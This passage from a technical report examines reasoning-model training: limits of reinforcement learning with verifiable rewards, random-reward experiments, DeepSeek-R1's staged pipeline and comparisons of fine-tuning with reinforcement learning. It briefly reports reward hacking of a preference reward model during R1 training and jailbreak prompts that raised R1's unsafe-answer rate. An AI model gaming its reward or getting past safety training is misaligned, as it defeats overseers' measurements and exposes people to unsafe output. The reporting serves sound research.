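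By contrast, a distilled model, made by fine-tuning the same base on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, beat the base model at every number of attempts. A teacher's text can contain methods that the student would hardly ever produce, whereas in reinforcement learning the student learns only from its own attempts.

### Why training loses rare solutions

If the base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, only about 15% of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer. The other groups give GRPO no training signal for that problem, but updates on other problems still change the network. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of 3,000 prompts, traces the losses to such problems. Keeping the model's probabilities close to the base model's on these prompts preserved the rare solutions.

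In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add that most training effort goes to problems where more training can't improve pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is already negligible. Further training on that problem only narrows the range of solutions the model writes. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

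A theorem in Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, presents the loss as unavoidable under certain conditions. The theorem treats a language model as a fixed stock of strategies that it uses with different probabilities. If w₀ⱼ is the base model's probability of using strategy j and fⱼ is that strategy's average success rate, training for a time τ gives

wⱼ ∝ w₀ⱼ · exp( τ fⱼ )

Probabilities must sum to one, so a model can use one strategy more often only by using others less. If every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can shift toward it without lowering its success rate on any of them. The theorem also assumes that each strategy's success rate stays fixed and that training discovers no new strategies.

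### Replies: longer training, harder problems and a little teaching

One reply is that earlier runs were too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes two phases, in which training first narrows the set of problems a model can solve and then, if it continues long enough, widens it. The best-known attempt at longer training is NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which uses techniques such as a KL penalty with a periodically reset reference model to keep the run stable. According to its paper's title, prolonged training "expands reasoning boundaries". However, the run started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, rather than from a raw base model.

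*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which has four of ProRL's eight authors on its team, checked this one question at a time, with thousands of attempts at most questions. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved 2,388. The first version stayed ahead of its starting model on three kinds of puzzle at every number of attempts tested, so some expansion was real. But it was rare in mathematics, which accounted for only 9 of the second version's 48 newly solved questions.

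Such totals understate how useful the training was. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL got 96% right on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, although both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead by 40% to 30%.

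In a separate run, Wu and colleagues tracked a model over 300 training steps. On AIME 2025, pass@256 first rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, then ended at 66.7%. Those changes amount to only one or two problems, but on a larger olympiad set pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. This is the reverse of the two-phase account, unless 300 steps are too few to reach the second phase.

Another reply is to change which problems the model trains on. Chen and colleagues tried updating it only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO normally subtracts the group's mean reward, which would leave nothing to learn from when every attempt fails, so they skipped that step and gave each wrong answer a reward of −1. This shifts probability from the failed attempts to other answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They then built a method that focuses on such problems but still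 uses some others. At 256 attempts, it scored almost the same as the base model on three benchmarks and beat it by 63.3% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, a difference of three problems. They also found that ordinary training lets the model solve some problems it couldn't solve before, but stops it solving a larger number of others. So a fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new.

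In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the largest expansion in ability. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of what it could solve. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near that limit, half barely solvable and half slightly too hard. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then ran GRPO on a wider set. Across five models, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of the 538 test problems that the starting models never solved, 226 became solvable.

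These figures should be treated with some caution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the count gives 86. The comparison runs were also weak. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 24.0% of MATH500 problems on the first attempt, whereas Yue and colleagues reached 74.4% from the same base model. More importantly, the method includes supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's work. The result suggests that a few dozen demonstrations can help reinforcement learning solve problems the model could not solve before, which is compatible with the view that reinforcement learning alone rarely does so.

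### Lucky guesses

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object to the measure itself. One of their test sets contains probability problems with only 30 different answers. A program that picks among them at random would have a pass@256 of 99.98%. The untrained model reached 100% on this set after 8,192 attempts, but because random guessing could do about as well, this is weak evidence that the model understands probability.

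They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the two-problem example above, with τ at 20%, the base model scores 0% and the trained model scores 50%. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and at k = 256 the average τ under those weights is only about 0.4%.

The ranking changes with a stricter threshold. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved an average of 14.9% at least a fifth of the time and 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After GRPO, these figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%.

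*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. It argues that, by this stricter measure, reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K questions that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound derivation, as did 5 of 6 on a filtered set from AIME 2024. The trained model did no better, at 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. The base model also overtook the trained one on programming problems, which are hard to pass by guessing. So lucky guesses distort comparisons when models get thousands of attempts at problems with few possible answers, but they don't explain the whole pattern.

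### Selecting and improving methods

Experiments on public models can't fully separate new methods from old ones, because nobody knows every method a base model has picked up. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a task that uses arithmetic modulo 11 with made-up symbols in place of numbers. In some problems, the model has to find the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to compute forwards. In others, it is given the result and has to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backwards.

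They fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on forward solutions only, backward solutions only, or a mixture. All scored about 80% on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60%, the backward-only models at about 50%, and the mixed models exceeded 95%. The mixed models had learned to match the method to the problem. They also made fewer mistakes carrying out each method, which Liu's theorem doesn't account for.

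No new method appeared, even in the single-method models, which would have earned much more reward by discovering the other direction. But the models were small and training lasted at most 1,000 steps. The KL coefficient of 0.05, fifty times the value DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also made it harder for the models to move away from their starting point.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an "ability". Wu and colleagues point out that a language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so in the strictest sense a base model can already write every possible solution. In practice, the question is how rare a solution can be before we say the model is unable to produce it. Raising a success rate from 12% to 96% is a large gain for a user, even if the model learns no new method. Most of the measured effect of reinforcement learning is this kind of gain, though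 a smaller number of solutions do become available for the first time.

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so trained models can do more than repeat solutions from their training text. But the results don't show which training stage supplied the ability, because the training is not public and outsiders can't give the base model thousands of attempts at the same problem. Automatic proof checking also makes rare successes useful, since a system that can check every attempt needs only one that works. Such a system can benefit from a high pass@k even when its pass@1 is low.

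### Training on random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model has already learned, then a poor reward might sometimes work nearly as well as a good one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were correct. They report these gains on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
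|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| An incorrect answer chosen as the label | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards. Even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which usually limits a rise in a token's probability to 20%. This holds back rare tokens but never affects a token already at 90%, which cannot rise that much. Over many random updates, the model drifts towards what it already tends to do. One of this Qwen model's habits is to reason by writing code, even with no way to run it. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with code rose from about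 65% to over 90%, and that this habit correlated with higher accuracy.

Memorisation is a rival explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the training on newly generated calculations that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training erratic, and rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same signs of memorised test problems in the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B.

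Researchers have not settled on either explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems absent from the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math, and it describes clipping under random rewards mainly as changing how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a third explanation, in which stronger models benefit because fewer of their randomly rewarded answers are wrong. The studies are hard to compare because they differ in prompts, clipping and models.

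Whatever the mechanism, part of the measured gain on Qwen models doesn't depend on learning to solve problems better, since a change of prompt can have a similar effect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that one irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. This fits the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from undoing the harm of an unsuitable prompt template. An experiment on a Qwen model therefore needs a random-reward run for comparison before researchers can attribute much of the gain to the reward.

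### Demonstrations inside the base model

These results make it important to know what text a base model was trained on. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, so it learned to predict worked solutions in an assistant's style. Outsiders can't measure how much this helped DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because DeepSeek hasn't published that training text.

The Allen Institute's Olmo models allow closer study because their training data is public. For Olmo 3's RL-Zero branch, researchers can search all the base model's training data, including its mid-training data, for test problems and worked solutions.

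Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used versions of OLMo 2 7B saved during training to see when a model becomes ready for reinforcement learning. They tested these versions on newly generated arithmetic problems to rule out memorised answers. Early in pretraining, the model barely improved even when correct answers earned the reward. Later in pretraining, it improved when correct answers were rewarded, but random rewards had little effect. Once mid-training began, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains. Accuracy before reinforcement learning did not reliably predict how much a version would improve. Two versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

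Mao and colleagues also isolated the effect of mid-training by comparing the model at the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, with the model after just 5 billion tokens of mid-training. They trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With answers written by the mid-trained version, the pretrained version gained 2.9 points on average and the mid-trained version gained 13.7. With answers written by the pretrained version, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points, respectively.

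The best of 16 runs raised the mid-trained version's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but that figure overstates how well the method works. Picking the best run requires an answer key, which random rewards were meant to make unnecessary. The averages are better evidence, and they still show that brief training on selected data changed how the model responded to identical later training.

The prompt mattered too. With a model slightly further into mid-training, the team replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction contained no mathematics to learn from, so it must have helped by bringing out something the model had already learned.

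A model trained "without SFT" has therefore skipped a training stage but has still learned from demonstrations, because pretraining applies the same loss to a worked solution on a web page as SFT applies to one in a curated file. Skipping SFT still matters, since it removes concentrated training on chosen examples just before reinforcement learning. Despite all the solutions in its pretraining data, DeepSeek-V3-Base failed most attempts at AIME 2024 problems until reinforcement learning. The early OLMo 2 versions suggest that reinforcement learning without SFT achieves little on a model that has trained on too little text, although those versions had seen less text of every kind, not only fewer demonstrations.

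## How did DeepSeek-R1 combine the methods, and what did each stage change?

DeepSeek-R1 went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and reinforcement learning with preference rewards. DeepSeek published test scores for the intermediate models, so outsiders can compare performance before and after most stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the R1 report the clearest documentation of how to post-train a reasoning model. According to the book, Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed much the same recipe.

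### Four stages, two of which start from the base model

DeepSeek had already trained R1-Zero when it began this pipeline. It named the three intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Model | Training that produced it | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand reasoning examples (the "cold start") | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with checkable rewards and a reward for keeping to one language | Dev1 |
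| Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples of reasoning and other tasks | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, joined near the end by two reward models | Dev3 |

Training for Dev3 restarted from the base model rather than continuing from Dev2. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the base model as the starting point for both rounds of fine-tuning, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model's reasoning, describes the pipeline the same way. Wang and colleagues describe the larger round of fine-tuning as continuing from Dev2, which contradicts DeepSeek's account.

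The released model's weights therefore went through only one round of SFT and one stage of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, Dev1 and Dev2 influenced it only through text. R1-Zero generated the raw material for the cold start, and Dev2 generated the reasoning solutions that DeepSeek used to train Dev3.

R1-Zero served in this pipeline mainly to supply the first examples, but it took more than two-thirds of the post-training computation, or 101,000 of 147,000 processor-hours. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total comes to $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. That excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

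### The cold start

DeepSeek wanted a small set of solutions that were correct and also pleasant to read. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of several thousand problems, and DeepSeek kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. An algebra program compared the mathematical answers, and simple rules caught repetition and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3 then tidied the text and translated the reasoning into the language of the question. It also wrote a short explanation to follow the reasoning, because R1-Zero usually gave only a bare result. (Lambert's textbook puts the number of cold-start examples above 100,000, but DeepSeek's own figure is "thousands".)

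For programming problems, DeepSeek first had to create tests to check the model's solutions. It collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two competition sites that don't publish their test cases. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that known incorrect solutions failed.

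People also shaped the examples. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it using their versions as a guide, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek calls the motive primarily "product-driven", since users tend to like reasoning in the first person. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes the style mainly to engineering choices. The personal tone of R1's chain of thought is therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

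### Reinforcement learning with a language reward

Dev1 next went through the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero. DeepSeek set the clipping limit ε to 10 instead of the common 0.2, so a good answer could become eleven times as likely before the limit took effect. It found that lower values cut off the training signal from many tokens and hurt performance, while higher ones risked instability.

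The main addition was a reward for language consistency, which equals the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. DeepSeek added it directly to the other rewards. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and that one correct answer and one wrong answer have 30% of their words in the wrong language. Leaving out the format reward, the four answers compare as follows:

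| Answer | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one language | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Correct, mixed | 1.7 | 0.67 |
| Wrong, one language | 1.0 | −0.67 |
| Wrong, mixed | 0.7 | −1.25 |

Correctness still determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely, but on problems that the model always solves, language can be the only difference between answers. If three of four correct answers use one language and the fourth mixes two, the mixed answer gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer in the group. This holds even if only 5% of its words are in the wrong language, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

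DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had fine-tuned on R1's data. Over about 5,000 steps, language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left accuracy on AIME about the same but slightly lowered performance on LiveCodeBench, a test of competition programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read. The experiment supports the choice only indirectly, since R1 is about a hundred times larger and may respond differently.

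### Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples

Once Dev2's training had nearly levelled off, DeepSeek had it answer each of a large set of reasoning problems several times and kept only the correct answers. DeepSeek-V3 checked the answers that a simple rule could not compare with the reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples.

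About 200,000 more examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. Some came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data, and the team added software engineering tasks such as repairing programs and building web pages. For some requests, though not for greetings such as "hello", DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought before the answer, and annotators checked the results.

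General tasks made up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the 4.3 billion tokens, because they averaged about 1,400 tokens each, compared with 6,100 for mathematics and 7,400 for code. The standard SFT loss weights every token equally, so this stage trained the model overwhelmingly on long mathematical and programming solutions.

### The reward models and how far they are "human" feedback

In the last stage, DeepSeek used checkable rewards for reasoning problems and scores from two reward models for everything else. According to Interconnects, DPO, which the Allen Institute used between SFT and reinforcement learning, began to disappear from leading recipes around this time, as laboratories incorporated preferences into the reinforcement learning reward.

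DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using DeepSeek-V3 to choose the better answer in each pair. DeepSeek prompted V3 to write its own answer first, then compare the two candidates for correctness, relevance, concision and, where needed, creativity. V3 then gave one of five verdicts, ranging from the first answer being "significantly better" to the second being "significantly better". DeepSeek ran each comparison four times, randomly choosing which answer came first, and averaged the verdicts. It kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

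The safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each answer labelled safe or unsafe. It scores one answer at a time instead of comparing two. *DeepSeek-R1* says the labels were based on predefined safety guidelines, but does not specify whether people or a model applied them.

The helpfulness part of this stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Constitutional AI* divided the work the other way, with people judging helpfulness and a model judging harmlessness. Human preferences may still have influenced R1 indirectly, since DeepSeek-V3 had been through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before it became the judge. But unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, DeepSeek did not train the model on people's preferences among its answers. The clearest human contributions to R1 are in the fine-tuning data, where annotators wrote and checked examples.

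### Why the reward models came in only for the last 400 steps

The final stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek trained only on reasoning problems for the first 1,300. It added general requests and the two reward models only for the last 400 because it had found that longer training on preference scores could lead to reward hacking.

In one run, performance on Codeforces fell as the helpfulness reward rose, which DeepSeek interprets as the model learning to exploit errors in the reward model. A plot in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), covers about 700 steps of the run. The reward axis runs from 3.0 to 5.0, and the axis for problems solved at the first attempt runs from 28% to 36%, so performance fell by at most about eight percentage points.

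That interpretation is plausible, but the plot doesn't prove it. Training on general requests might weaken programming ability even with a perfect reward, because the updates change weights that programming also uses. DeepSeek could have tested the interpretation directly by having people judge whether the high-scoring answers were really better. The distinction mattered less for DeepSeek's decision about how long to train, since either explanation is a reason to keep this phase short.

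DeepSeek's KL penalty was much weaker than InstructGPT's, so the team relied mostly on stopping training early. The team also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text at this stage.

### What each stage changed

DeepSeek reports these scores for the intermediate models:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
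|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
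| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which scored 15.6% on AIME at the beginning of R1-Zero's training. The cold start's few thousand examples raised that score by about 43 points. Dev1 still scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes as a partial degradation in reasoning and attributes to the small number of examples. But Dev1 wasn't trained from R1-Zero, so the gap doesn't show that the cold start made reasoning worse.

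The base model scored 58.6 on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, according to the *Nature* supplement. R1-Zero's training lowered that score to 46.6, because none of its rewards depended on following a user's instructions beyond the format, while the cold start raised it to 71.7. The cold start slightly lowered the model's score on short factual questions, from 20.1 to 17.8.

Dev2 started from Dev1, so the difference between their scores shows the effect of a single stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The model improved mostly at what the reward measured. It gained 15 points on AIME, 16 on the Chinese olympiad and about 150 rating points on Codeforces, while its IFEval score hardly changed and its ArenaHard score fell by 4 points. The exception was factual accuracy, which rose by 10 points although the training included no tasks on recalling isolated facts.

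Dev3 shows how much of this a model can acquire by imitation. With no reinforcement learning of its own, it scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 74.0% for Dev2, the model whose solutions it had learned from. The difference is only about one problem out of 30, but Dev3 did not fall behind. Removing Dev2's incorrect solutions from the training data may have helped. The gain was larger on Aider-Polyglot, from 25.6 to 44.8, which DeepSeek credits to the added software engineering data. Since the 800,000 examples changed the reasoning, general and software data at once, the scores don't isolate each part's contribution.

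The last stage produced the largest gains on open-ended requests, with AlpacaEval up by about 25 points and ArenaHard by 17. The AIME score improved only marginally, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than at any earlier stage. DeepSeek calls the improvements in both mathematics and code marginal, which understates the programming gain. That gain more likely came from the 1,300 steps on reasoning problems, and the chat gains from the 400 steps with preference rewards, but DeepSeek published no scores from step 1,300 to confirm this.

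The chat gains also call for some caution. GPT-4-Turbo, not people, judged the answers on both AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. DeepSeek showed it only the final answers to reduce any bias towards length. But DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the helpfulness pairs using a judging prompt in the same style as ArenaHard's, so the last stage trained R1 towards criteria very close to the test's own. Part of the 17-point gain may reflect that match. Human votes also suggest that R1 was strong at chat. In January 2025, it shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model in a style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. Those votes cover only the finished model, so the result can't be attributed to a particular stage.

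On LiveCodeBench, every model from R1-Zero onwards solved at least 98% of the easy problems. The improvement came from the harder ones:

| LiveCodeBench difficulty | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 58.8 | 73.3 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Hard | 17.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |

All these figures come from one run of the pipeline, and DeepSeek did not publish a version with a stage left out. DeepSeek calls both SFT and reinforcement learning "indispensable", arguing that reinforcement learning alone risks reward hacking on open-ended tasks and that SFT alone would keep the model from discovering better reasoning. The scores are consistent with this, but they don't show that R1 needed two rounds of each. A model trained from the base on the 800,000 examples and then directly on preferences might have done nearly as well.

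### Losses that remained

R1 never recovered all of R1-Zero's abilities. It scored 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 9.3 points lower on the Chinese olympiad, the cleaner of the mathematics tests. On AIME, R1 led by 1.9 points, or about half a problem, but both models scored 86.7% when each gave its most common answer from 64 attempts. In competition mathematics, the longer pipeline mostly made the solutions readable without making them correct more often.

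DeepSeek does not isolate the cause. It acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "current human priors", so rewriting that reasoning in a human style could have removed something useful. The mix of fine-tuning data could also explain the GPQA result, since only about 10,000 of the 800,000 examples cover science. The amount of training differed too, since R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on reasoning problems alone.

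Compared with DeepSeek-V3, R1 was far better at reasoning and scored higher on open-ended requests. It remained slightly worse at following exact instructions, scoring 83.3 on IFEval against V3's 86.1. It also retained some of R1-Zero's behaviors, such as occasionally reasoning in English when the question was in neither English nor Chinese.

The stage scores include no safety test, so they can't show what the safety reward model achieved. In tests reported in the *Nature* supplement, the finished model was less safe than DeepSeek-V3. R1 without an external filter gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions, against 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. When the team added jailbreak prompts, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training, the figures rose to 85.9% and 36.4%. DeepSeek's service adds a risk-control system that doesn't come with the downloadable weights. It reduced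 R1's rate under jailbreaks to 4.3%, mostly by refusing to answer.

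## What does supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning gain and cost?

DeepSeek published no version of R1 trained without the cold start, so the scores for each training stage can't show how much the cold start helped. Experiments that prepare the same model in different ways provide better evidence. They suggest that SFT can bring a weak model to the point where reinforcement learning can work, using little compute. Too much SFT, or SFT on unsuitable examples, leaves the model a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

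### Why the two methods change a model differently

SFT raises the probability of an answer that somebody else wrote, however unlikely the model was to write it. Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model wrote itself. Jiang and colleagues make the contrast exact by writing SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning. For a prompt x with example answer y*, the SFT update equals

the average over the model's own answers y of w(y) · ∇ log p(y | x), where w(y) = 1 / p(y | x) if y = y*, and 0 otherwise

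Here ∇ log p(y | x) is the change to the network that makes answer y more likely. Reinforcement learning uses the same expression with the reward in place of w. If the model would write y* once in 100 attempts, SFT acts like reinforcement learning with a reward of 100 for y* and zero for every other answer, including other correct ones. If it would write y* once in a million attempts, the implied reward is a million. Reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per question would almost never sample that answer.

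SFT can therefore teach a model things it would hardly ever write, but it may also change the model more than the task requires. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measures this change with KL divergence. If a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, in many different wordings, the smallest change that makes it always correct is to drop the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their existing proportions. The KL divergence from the old model is log(1/0.25), or 1.39. Training the model to always give one particular correct answer, which it used to write 1% of the time, gives a divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6.

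Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct model closest to the starting model. The proof relies on assumptions that neural networks don't strictly meet, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the outcome of a particular run.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters

The simplest comparison uses each method alone. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning from the base model, for more than 10,000 steps. For distillation, it fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 examples prepared for R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores:

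| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher on every test, and training the 32-billion-parameter model this way took much less computing because SFT doesn't require the model to generate and check thousands of long answers. But someone has to train the teacher first, and training R1-Zero alone took 101,000 processor-hours. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the more efficient choice for small models, but that going beyond the best existing models may take a stronger base model and more reinforcement learning.

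A distilled model may need very few examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen base model on fewer than 1,000 past AIME problems, each with one solution by R1, and kept the wrong solutions, about one in seven. After five passes through the data, the model outperformed three open models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had trained on about 129,000 problems. Past AIME problems are unusually good preparation for an AIME test, so the result may not carry over fully to other subjects.

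### Magistral: reinforcement learning with and without traces

Neither comparison tests the usual order, in which SFT prepares a model for reinforcement learning. Mistral tested that order with a 24-billion-parameter model and came to a different view of distillation.

The teacher was Magistral Medium, which Mistral had trained from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct by reinforcement learning without reasoning traces. The student, Magistral Small, started from Mistral Small 3 Instruct, so it too could already follow instructions. Mistral fine-tuned it for four passes on correct solutions written by Magistral Medium, mixed with 10% general instruction data, and then applied reinforcement learning. For comparison, Mistral also trained the 24-billion-parameter model with each method alone:

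| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | SFT on traces | Both (Magistral Small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 86.7 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, single attempt | 51.9 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| AIME 2025, most common of 64 answers | 66.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (v5) | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |

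Reinforcement learning alone roughly matched distillation for Mistral's model, which *Magistral* presents as contradicting DeepSeek's finding for small models. The results differ mostly in the reinforcement learning runs, where Mistral's model reached 65.8% on AIME 2024 and DeepSeek's reached 47.0%, although Mistral's was smaller. Mistral may have had a better training recipe, but its model had also already learned to follow instructions, and the published results don't show how much each contributed. Mistral's teacher was also weaker than DeepSeek's R1, which would have limited its distilled model's performance.

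The combination had higher single-attempt scores than reinforcement learning alone on every benchmark in the table except GPQA. It scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025, which is the fairer of the two AIME tests because Mistral used AIME 2024 to choose the fine-tuned checkpoint.

Supervised fine-tuning first may also have drawbacks. Mistral found that the fine-tuned model's answers had far lower entropy, meaning the model spread its probability over fewer alternatives, and the company loosened GRPO's upper clipping limit to encourage exploration. Between SFT and the end of training, the single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose by about 5 points, while the score for the most common answer fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. The fall amounts to only two problems, and there was no such fall on AIME 2025.

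### Does SFT memorise?

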